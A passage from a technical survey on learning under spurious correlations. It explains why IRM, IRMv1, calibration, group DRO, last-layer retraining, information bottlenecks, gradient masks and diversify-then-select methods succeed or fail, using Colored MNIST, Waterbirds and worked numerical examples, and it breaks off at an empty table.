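Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require a classifier to be calibrated in every environment separately, a condition that is easier to check on a trained classifier. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% probability of illness are ill. Suppose the true share among those patients is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. The features that led to the 90% prediction then go with different rates of illness in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on an unstable relation.

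On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses the digit and reports 75% confidence is calibrated in both training environments. One that uses the colour and reports 85% confidence is miscalibrated in both, because it is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

This calibration condition is closely related to IRM's. Wald and colleagues prove that if the expected label given a classifier's output is the same in every environment, remapping the outputs can make the classifier calibrated in all of them without raising its squared error in any. Like the earlier conditions, calibration has to be combined with accuracy, because a constant prediction can satisfy it. Wald and colleagues suggest choosing among trained models by their calibration across environments, correcting a model's outputs after training, or adding a calibration penalty to the loss.

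Calibration does not always lead to a purely causal rule, because a calibrated classifier can use stable effects of the label as well as its causes. This helps with prediction but not with identifying causes. Wald and colleagues give the example of lung cancer, where smoking is a cause, signs of disease on an X-ray are effects that look the same in every hospital, and marks that technicians put on the image vary. For linear regression with normal noise, where every effect of the label among the inputs is unstable, they prove that calibration recovers the causal weights exactly, given enough environments.

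Their theory assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the environment does not act on the label directly. For regression, they also require the predicted variance to match the actual variance. The causal rule cannot meet this requirement in the regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20, so calibration in their sense fails there, although IRMv1 succeeds.

### How IRMv1 can choose colour

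Kamath and colleagues found a version of Colored MNIST in which IRMv1 relies on the spurious feature, colour, more than ERM does. They flip 10% of the labels instead of 25%, so shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, instead of 20% and 10%. Shape is now the better predictor in both environments, which should make the problem easier.

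In the two-bit notation, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

a² + b² − ka + bm(2ka − 1) = 0

for both values of m. This holds if b = 0 and a is 0 or k, which are the constant rule and the shape rule. But it also holds if

a = 1/(2k) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4k²)

These two extra solutions, one with positive b and one with negative b, use colour. They exist only when k² is greater than 1/2, so shape has to predict the label correctly more than about 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it does so 75% of the time, so the problem happens not to arise there. With k = 0.8, the solution with positive b is 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂. The table gives Kamath and colleagues' losses, which are half the squared error.

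| Rule | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 25% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as originally stated (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The flawed rule avoids the penalty because its errors offset each other. When shape and colour disagree, it predicts 0.29 or −0.29, which is too close to zero in both training environments. When they agree, it predicts 0.96 or −0.96, which is slightly too extreme. Scaling all the predictions by one factor would reduce one error but increase the other, and these effects cancel, so the derivative is zero.

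More environments don't necessarily help. The flawed rule satisfies the condition for every value of m, and it has a lower training loss than the shape rule whenever colour is wrong less than about 29% of the time on average. So IRMv1 fails here when the spurious correlation is strong in training, and adding environments where it is similarly strong doesn't fix this. Raising λ worsens the failure, because it moves the solution from ERM's rule towards one that puts more weight on colour.

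The failure was milder with neural networks. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss on images built this way, but IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Checking calibration at each output value exposes the flawed rule, because where the rule predicts 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. Wald and colleagues report that calibration across environments finds the correct rule in this scenario. The method needs enough examples at each output value to compare label frequencies. By the calculation above, REx also finds the correct rule, but it needs the flip rate to be constant, as it is here.

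Requiring exact invariance causes a different failure with real samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 works and changed their probabilities by up to half a percentage point, as sampling error might. No useful rule then satisfied the invariance condition exactly in all three environments, and with unlimited λ, IRMv1 returned the rule that always outputs zero. A moderate λ is more robust, but no one had a principled way to choose it.

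### Too few environments

The original IRM condition can select spurious features even with unlimited data and no approximation. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which the label is 1 or −1 and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. This mean is the same in every environment for the invariant features but varies between environments for the d_e spurious features. The classifier receives a mixture of all the features.

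As a small example of the construction, suppose that a photograph has one shape feature, with mean Y, and two spurious features, one for grass and one for fences. All three have variance 1, and there are equally many cows (Y = 1) and camels (Y = −1). In one country the grass feature has mean 3Y and the fence feature has mean Y, and in the other these means are swapped. The mean of each spurious feature therefore differs between the countries, but the sum of the two features has mean 4Y and variance 2 in both, so the best way to predict Y from the sum is also the same.

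A representation that returns the sum therefore satisfies the IRM condition. It misclassifies about 0.2% of the photographs, while the shape feature alone misclassifies 16%. IRM minimises risk among the representations that satisfy its condition, so it favours a rule that uses the sum. In a country where farmers keep camels on fenced grass and cows on open sand, the means of both spurious features reverse, and the rule that uses only the sum misclassifies 99.8% of the photographs.

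In general, let μₑ be the vector of spurious means in environment e and σₑ² their variance. The construction needs a vector u with

u·μₑ = σₑ² in every environment

The best weight on the feature u·z, where z is the vector of spurious features, is then the same in every environment. There is one equation per environment and one unknown per spurious feature, so a solution exists whenever the number of environments is at most d_e and the mean vectors are linearly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with more than d_e environments, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition and has a nonzero optimal classifier ignores the spurious features. IRM then selects the best invariant rule.

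This result also requires the environments to differ in a suitable way. In the example, a third country where both means are Y would show that the sum's relationship to Y varies, because the sum would have mean 2Y there instead of 4Y. A third country where both means are 2Y would not show this, because the sum would still have mean 4Y.

The straightforward fix is to collect more environments than there are spurious features, but nobody knows how many spurious features a set of photographs contains. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect spurious features to far outnumber environments in most high-dimensional problems.

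### Nonlinear representations

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. They draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its examples. The representation returns only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor uses the same weights as ERM. For photographs, such a predictor would use the animal's shape if the landscape resembles one of the training countries and would use the landscape otherwise.

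Only examples outside the balls contribute to the IRMv1 penalty, and their share shrinks exponentially with d_e. With 100 spurious features and one choice of radius, the share is less than one in 250,000, so a realistic sample would probably contain no example that distinguishes this predictor from the invariant one. In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious relations also reverse there and are strong enough, the predictor is wrong on at least roughly 97.5% of examples.

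This proves that scoring well on the IRMv1 objective does not guarantee good predictions in a distant environment. It doesn't prove that training would return such a function, and the function looks contrived. Still, a network can learn to recognise which environment an image came from, as Marty and colleagues' networks did from watermarks.

Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation treat each one separately. They cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can improve on ERM only if the environments overlap substantially. Collecting environments that cover all possible spurious relations would also remove the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do just as well in that case, presumably because spurious relations that reverse would mostly cancel out in the pooled data. They say all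 their results extend to REx and similar objectives.

### When a few environments are enough

The results so far give very different counts. The table shows them for a problem with ten causal or invariant features and ten spurious ones.

| Result | Main assumptions | Environments required | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Linear regression, Φ of rank r | More than d − r + d/r | 13 (r = 10) |
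| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Linear classification, normal features with equal variances within each group | More than d_e | 11 |
| Wald and colleagues, classification | Linear classifier, normal features with any covariances | More than 2d_e | 21 |
| Wald and colleagues, regression | Linear regression, d_c causes, constant noise | More than the larger of d_c + 2 and d_e | 13 |
| Kamath and colleagues | Finitely many possible inputs and labels, smoothly related environments | Two, with rare exceptions | 2 |

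Kamath and colleagues' count is much lower because they make two assumptions. The first is that the probabilities in each environment are analytic functions of some underlying parameters. Such functions are so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation between features and label could be constant over the range of training environments and start to change just outside it. They construct an example in which even infinitely many training environments fail for this reason.

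The second assumption is that there are finitely many possible inputs, and therefore finitely many different representations. Each one that isn't truly invariant would pass in two environments only by coincidence, so two environments drawn at random rule out all the non-invariant ones with probability one. With continuous features, as in the grass and fence example, there are infinitely many ways to combine the spurious features, and for any two environments, some combination fits both.

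The number of possible digital photographs is finite, so the theorem could apply to them. But it assumes that we know the exact distribution in each environment. An image has a huge number of possible representations, and with a limited sample, many that are not invariant would be too close to invariant for us to reject. The theorem also concerns the original IRM condition. For the single-number version that IRMv1 approximates, Kamath and colleagues proved a similar result only for infinitely many training environments. The flawed colour rule shows that even the right set of solutions can include a bad one.

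This helps explain why two environments sufficed on Colored MNIST. The dataset has one spurious feature with two values, so even the linear theory for classification would require only two environments. Photographs from real hospitals or farms may contain many spurious features, so success on Colored MNIST is a poor guide to how many environments they would require.

### Choosing the kind of invariance from the data

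IRM, REx and calibration all favour features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. Whether that is the right kind of stability depends on the causal structure. If a disease produces symptoms in the same way everywhere but is more common in one hospital, the distribution of symptoms given the disease is stable, while the probability of disease given the symptoms is not. Imposing the wrong condition may make the method discard useful features.

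Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method that doesn't require the user to know the structure. It considers three conditions on the features:

1. Given the label, the features are independent of the environment. This suits data in which the label causes the inputs.
2. Given the features, the label is independent of the environment. This suits data in which the inputs cause the label.
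3. The features are independent of the environment. This suits certain problems with a hidden common cause.

For each condition k, the method computes a violation Vₖ, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero if the condition holds. It adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

λ·Σₖ αₖVₖ, where αₖ is proportional to exp(−βVₖ)

The method gives the largest weight to the condition with the smallest violation, and raises β during training so that one condition dominates. The reasoning is that features can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but can satisfy a wrong one only by losing information. The theory assumes that one of three corresponding causal structures generated the data, that environments act through hidden variables without directly changing the relation between input and label, and that the environments vary enough to distinguish the structures.

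In simulations with three environments, Behnam and Wang identified the right structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 examples. On data simulated from published causal networks, where the right structure is known, they did so in 75% to 95% of runs. Identification was unstable with only two environments. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the three conditions held exactly, and the condition the method selected depended on which style they held out.

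Their Colored MNIST experiment is harder to interpret. The new method reached 45.2% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for ERM, 24.3% for REx and 21.3% for IRM. Even the new method did worse than the 50% that guessing would give, and Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight using test accuracy. They attribute IRM's low score to the condition it imposes, which they argue is the wrong one. This explanation seems doubtful. Colouring the digits changes neither how often each digit occurs nor how it relates to the label, so the digit's shape satisfies all three conditions, and IRM's condition does not rule it out. Differences in training and tuning are a more likely cause, since Arjovsky and colleagues obtained 66.9% with the same kind of penalty.

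## Models that reach zero training loss in every environment

The penalties in the previous section compare losses, derivatives or calibration between environments. When a large network fits every training example exactly, its loss is zero in every environment, so the penalties have no differences to measure on the training data. Selecting for good performance in every environment can still favour a causal rule in such networks, but only indirectly.

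### When low loss everywhere favours the causal rule

If an animal's shape determines the label without error, ERM on the pooled photographs can learn the shape rule, because only the landscape rule misclassifies cows on sand and camels on grass. ERM did the same in the earlier example with a reversed feature.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for linear classification in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They assume that the label depends on the causal features in the same way in every environment and that a gap separates the causal features of the two classes. If every combination of causal and spurious features that can occur in future already occurs in some training environment, ERM achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, however the frequencies of the combinations change. The classifier may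 still give some weight to the landscape, but this does no harm because it classifies every possible combination correctly.

That theorem is about error on whole distributions. With a finite sample, a network can classify the few cows on sand correctly without using their shape.

### Memorising the exceptions

Take 1,000 photographs, 500 from each of two countries, and let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The landscape g (1 for grass, −1 for sand) matches the label except in 10 photographs from the first country and 20 from the second. The shape always matches the label, but it is a faint signal in the pixels, h = 0.05y. Each photograph also has accidental details that identify it, which we can represent by a feature zᵢ that is 1 for photograph i and 0 for all others. A linear model then predicts

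f(x) = a·h + b·g + Σ cᵢzᵢ

One way to fit the data is to set a = 20 and all other weights to zero, which uses only the shape. Another is to set b = 1 and memorise the 30 exceptions with cᵢ = 2yᵢ. For an exception, the landscape contributes −y and the memorised detail adds 2y, so the prediction is y.

Both models return exactly the right label for all 1,000 photographs. Their squared error is therefore zero in both countries, and the difference in risk, the IRMv1 penalty and miscalibration on the training photographs are also zero. Increasing a penalty's weight cannot distinguish the models, because any multiple of zero is zero. But a new photograph has none of the memorised details, so the second model relies on the landscape and misclassifies every new cow on sand.

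When several models reach zero training loss, the training algorithm determines which one is learned. For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent that starts from zero weights converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 400 for the shape model and 1 + 30 × 4 = 121 for the model that memorises. The smallest possible sum is about 91, for a mixture of the two that relies mostly on the landscape. The table shows how the solution changes with the number of exceptions. Its middle columns give the contributions of shape and landscape to the prediction for a new cow on grass.

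| Exceptions among 1,000 | Shape | Landscape | Prediction for a new cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.89 | −0.80 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.73 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

The training loss is zero in every row, yet from 90 exceptions upwards the model classifies a new cow on sand correctly. Varied environments help here because they add exceptions that the model would have to memorise. More photographs with the same 3% of exceptions would also help, since each new exception raises the figure for memorising while the figure for the shape rule stays at 400. This would not work if the shape were also unreliable, because a shape rule that misread one photograph in ten would have its own exceptions to memorise, and their number would grow with the data too.

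### Worst-group training on Waterbirds

One might hope to solve the problem by training directly on the cases where the spurious relation fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which applies worst-case training to groups of examples:

minimise, over f, the largest average training loss in any group

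Each group is a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as "cow on sand". A researcher who uses the method therefore has to know what the spurious feature is and record its value for every training example.

Their Waterbirds data set places photographed birds on new backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images contain 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images in three ways: with standard settings until it fitted the data, with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual, and with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the data. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

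| Training | ERM, training images | Group DRO, training images | ERM, test images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

With standard settings, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and group DRO both classified every training example correctly but did much worse on test examples from the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. On MNLI, ERM reached 65.7% and group DRO 66.4%. Group DRO was still ahead on Waterbirds, perhaps because it took a different path to the same training accuracy.

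Regularisation, which here means preventing a perfect fit, did not help by itself. It made ERM much worse on Waterbirds, because a network that could not fit every training example failed on the smallest group. Group DRO prevents the network from neglecting that group, so once it could no longer memorise everything, it had to learn patterns that worked for all four groups, and its worst-group accuracy rose to about 85%. Early stopping also helped group DRO on MNLI (77.7%, against 66.0% for ERM), but a stronger weight penalty did not.

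Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group, which has only 56 training images, was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images. The gap for the largest group was 1.0 point.

### Larger models and smaller data sets

Restricting the size of a network also limits what it can memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all groups counted equally in the training loss.

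For Waterbirds, they trained simple classifiers, each using between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features that still misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the networks that fitted all the training data had errors above 60%. Average test error fell as the models grew on both data sets, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen a larger model.

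Simulations indicated that the spurious feature was responsible for the large models' disadvantage. When it was replaced with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Size also stopped being a disadvantage when the groups were equally large, as one would expect if relying on the spurious feature then meant memorising too many exceptions.

Their theorem describes a case like the one above in which the causal feature is unreliable. A model that uses it has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, but a model that uses a precise spurious feature only has to memorise the minority. If the minority is small enough, the large model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while the worst-group error of a model that cannot memorise is below one quarter. The proof requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a far more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds.

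In this setting, weighting the groups has no effect on the final large model. For classifiers that can separate the training data, the logistic loss leads to the same largest-margin boundary whatever positive weights the examples have. Discarding data does change the result. In the photograph example, we could keep the 30 exceptions and 30 of the other photographs, with cows and camels equally common on each kind of ground. The landscape would then not help predict the label, and its weight would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA in this way and trained a large network on the remaining 3.4% of the data. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data.

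### A theorem about exact fits

These failures might be due to particular training algorithms. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some problems every algorithm that fits all the training examples must fail. Their inputs have the form

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

where μ_c is the direction of the causal signal, μ_s is the direction of the spurious signal and θ is the strength of the spurious relation, which differs between two training environments. The number of input dimensions is much larger than the number of examples. They measure a classifier by its highest error over all values of θ from −1 to 1.

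For any two sample sizes above 65, with θ = 1 in the first environment, they show that there are signal strengths for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A simple classifier fits all the training examples.
2. Every linear classifier that an algorithm learns from the data, and that fits all the examples with at least a small chosen margin, has a worst-case error of at least 50%.
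3. A different algorithm, which does not have to fit every example, has a worst-case error as low as we like.

The classifier that points exactly along μ_c also fits all the training examples, but with so few examples, no algorithm can identify it among the many classifiers that fit them exactly.

The learned classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. In very many dimensions, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other, so the classifier fits an example mainly by giving it a positive weight. If θ = 0 in the second environment, the spurious part of the classifier comes only from the first environment and is proportional to the sum of the weights there. The classifier would ignore the spurious signal only if those weights added up to about zero, but fitting all the examples requires positive weights.

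This argument also suggests that the problem goes away if the spurious relation reverses in the second environment, because positive weights in both environments can then cancel its contribution. The theorem therefore limits how far θ may fall. For two samples of equal size, θ must be at least about −0.01, so the theorem covers environments in which the relation weakens or disappears, but not one in which it clearly reverses. It can cover reversals when one sample is far larger than the other. The theorem applies only to linear classifiers, though Wald and colleagues expect similar results for others.

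In simulations with 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0, IRMv1, REx, group DRO and two methods that match feature distributions were all more robust than ERM when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods began to fit every training example and their advantage over ERM shrank. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

The algorithm that succeeds has two stages. It first trains a separate classifier in each environment on half of the data, fitting those examples exactly if it can. It then uses the other half to choose only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, the weights on the outputs of the two classifiers. The weights have to give examples with y = 1 the same average score in both environments, which in large samples requires

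v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0

With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the weights −0.5 and 1 meet the condition. The spurious parts cancel and half of the causal part remains. One weight has to be negative, as in the regression example with weights of 2 and −1. Two numbers are too few to memorise the second half of the data, so the invariance condition has an effect there.

On Waterbirds, a fairness penalty in ordinary training stopped working once the classifier fitted all the training data. In a two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference in error rates between backgrounds by about 20%, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the same images, so the experiment supports keeping the second stage small but does not test whether held-out data helps.

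### Retraining only the last layer

A network that predicts from the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. A network trained only on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had features for both bird and background, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

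As a remedy, they keep the trained network but replace its last layer, a linear classifier. They fit the new layer to a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. The table gives test accuracy in per cent before and after the replacement.

| Data set | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
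| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These worst-group results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Building the balanced set still requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it, but for far fewer examples. Using held-out data also matters, since Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they retrained the last layer on examples the network had already seen. This may be because the network's features already separate the training examples it has memorised.

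Average accuracy fell on all four data sets, because the background is useful when test images resemble the training images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for ERM between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on the training distribution. Because of this trade-off, anyone choosing by performance on an ordinary test set would be unlikely to pick the retrained layer.

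The method can only reweight features that the network has already learned. The Waterbirds network started from weights trained on ImageNet, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretrained weights, on images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture, as in Shah's experiments. They could usually recover the harder feature from the network even when both halves always matched the label, but did so much less well when the harder pictures were cars and trucks. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without normal textures raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave a share of 81.4%.

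*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The successes above come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, so they are only indirect evidence about what the largest pretrained networks have learned or memorised.

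### When the causal features already determine the label

Memorisation is a problem of limited samples, but invariance can fail to single out the causal rule even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues show this with an example much like the photographs. Let s and g be the signs of shape and landscape, let the label always equal s, and let g usually match it. Consider the classifiers

sign(a·s + b·g), with a > |b|

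The shape always outweighs the landscape, so every one of these classifiers has zero error in every environment. If the loss counts errors, they all satisfy the IRM condition too, since no classifier can have error below zero. Both results still hold if we add more environments with the same possible values of s and g.

The classifiers differ when a new environment has a landscape outside the training range. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a cow in a desert three times as "sandy" as any in training (g = −3) gets a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier labels it a camel. Only classifiers with b = 0 are right in every landscape. This tie does not arise in the original Colored MNIST. Some of its labels are flipped, so the digit's shape does not fully determine the label, and colour adds information about it. The tie may be more typical of photographs that people labelled by looking at the animal.

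To break the tie, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which selects the low-risk predictor whose output carries the least information. They measure information by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the output. Suppose landscape and shape agree 90% of the time, and cows and camels are equally common. A score that uses both features takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, while one that uses only shape takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. A score that uses only landscape also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is wrong 10% of the time, so the limit on risk excludes it.

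The bottleneck alone can select the wrong features. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two causal features differ, and a single spurious feature predicts the label more accurately. Keeping both causal features takes 2 bits but the spurious one takes only 1, so the bottleneck favours the spurious feature. The invariance condition rules out that feature if its accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with the invariance condition. In practice they replace entropy with the variance of the network's output, which is easier to compute. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent.

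| Data set | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, shape fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (photographs of objects) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on the two versions of Colored MNIST fit the theory well. The bottleneck helps on the version where shape determines the label, and IRM helps on the original version, where it does not. The bottleneck alone gets 50.2% on the original version, which is no better than guessing. On the photographs, adding the invariance penalty to the bottleneck made the results worse, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to tuning.

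Their guarantee depends on the new environments containing no causal features outside the training range. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee success without this condition, because two boundaries can both separate all the training shapes but classify a new shape differently. The variance penalty also doesn't detect memorised exceptions. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, both exact fits return 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, so their outputs have the same variance.

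### Agreement between gradients

One can look at how each environment would change the model during training, instead of comparing finished models. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, by Parascandolo and colleagues, illustrates the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has the solutions marked with red arrows, and the other has them written in by hand. A reader can solve every puzzle by learning to read both kinds of marking, but each of those skills helps with only one book, whereas learning to play chess helps with both.

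In gradient descent, each environment's gradient gives a direction of change for every weight in the network. Ordinary training averages these gradients, so a strong signal from one environment can change a weight even if it is irrelevant elsewhere. Parascandolo and colleagues' method, the AND-mask, updates a weight only if enough of the d environments agree on the direction:

|Σₑ sign(gradient in environment e)| ≥ τ·d

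With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine have to agree if none of the gradients is zero.

"Learning explanations that are hard to vary" tested the AND-mask on synthetic data in which a complicated spiral pattern determined the label in every environment, and each environment also had its own simple shortcut. A single straight boundary could exploit all the shortcuts at once. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, while IRM and several standard forms of regularisation failed. In a second test, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each image was treated as its own environment and was given a random label. An ordinary network memorised these labels, but a mask with even a fairly low threshold prevented this, and a network with the mask still learned from the correct labels.

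In the example with 1,000 photographs, a strict mask (τ = 1) would also work. A detail that identifies a single photograph produces a gradient only in that photograph's country, so the mask blocks updates to its weight and the model can't memorise the exceptions. The exceptions keep causing errors until the model learns to use the faint shape signal, and it then no longer gives the landscape any weight.

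By requiring gradients to agree, the mask can stop a network from memorising or from combining a different shortcut for each environment, but it does not block a shortcut that all environments share. In the original Colored MNIST, the loss in each training environment is lowest at a positive weight on colour, and only the size of that weight differs. The mask lets the weight grow, then freezes it between the two values, well above zero.

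Strict agreement can also stop training too early. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes "dead zones", regions where the environments' gradients disagree and the mask leaves no gradient to follow, and proposes a modified mask to avoid them. Parascandolo and colleagues themselves thought the AND-mask unlikely to be practical for every application. In their largest test, they trained a network to imitate a skilled player of the video game CoinRun on 64 levels and tested it on 2,000. The mask lowered the test loss in the best runs, but they had to compare gradients from successive training steps because standard software sums the gradients within a batch before they can be compared efficiently.

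## Choosing among trained models with held-out environments

The methods so far change how a single model learns. Another approach is to train several models that fit the training data equally well, then keep the one that does best in an environment not used in training. This can work only if at least one model relies on the right features and models that rely on the wrong ones do worse in the held-out environment.

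### Training models that disagree

Retraining with new random seeds is the easiest way to get several candidates, but the resulting models may all rely on the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, independently trained two networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. They used a few labelled test images to choose between the networks, but accuracy in the worst group was only 36.0%.

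Their own method, DivDis, makes the candidates differ on purpose. It uses unlabelled images from the environment where the model will work. One network feeds several output layers, called heads, and each head makes its own predictions. Training minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ₁ Σ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ Dᵢ

where the middle sum runs over pairs of heads. Lᵢ is the loss of head i on the labelled training images, so every head has to fit them. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero if one head's answer is no help in guessing the other's. Dᵢ penalises a head that predicts the classes in implausible proportions, for example by calling every unlabelled animal a cow.

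Suppose all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, but the unlabelled photographs show the four combinations equally often. A head that uses shape and a head that uses landscape both fit the training data, and their predictions on the unlabelled photographs are independent. Two heads that both use landscape always agree, so they have one bit of mutual information. Rewarding disagreement alone would be riskier than penalising mutual information, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse its answers. Two heads that always disagree also have one bit of mutual information.

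The penalty depends on which unlabelled photographs are available. If 90% of the animals in them still stand on their usual ground, the shape and landscape rules have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the penalty counts against the pair of heads we want.

To choose a head, DivDis has a person label the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most (16 by default), then picks the head that classifies the most of them correctly. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on data sets that Lee and colleagues altered so that the spurious feature always matches the label in training.

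| Data set | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA (open mouth, with lipstick as the spurious feature) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| MNLI (with negation as the spurious feature) | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

The comparison gives DivDis an advantage, because the other two methods had no examples, labelled or unlabelled, in which the spurious relation fails. But DivDis with four labels also beat two further methods that had 128 labels. One added the labelled images to ERM's training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer.

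DivDis had mixed results on less artificial problems. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. On the ordinary CelebA data, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while the best competitor reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels.

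Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their candidates one after another. Their method, D-BAT, first trains a model in the usual way. It then trains a second model to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty for agreement on an unlabelled image is

−log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the first model's probabilities for the two classes, and q₁ and q₂ are the second model's. If the first model gives a cow on sand a 90% probability of being a camel, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model does the same and 0.20 when it gives a 90% probability to "cow".

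Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two binary features predict the label equally well, the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training. The second model then uses only the other feature. They also explain that the method can fail if it is easier to tell unlabelled images from training images than to learn a new feature. The second model could then disagree by keeping the first model's shortcut on the training images and reversing it on the unlabelled ones.

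The next table gives D-BAT's test accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from a different source than the test images.

| Data set | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
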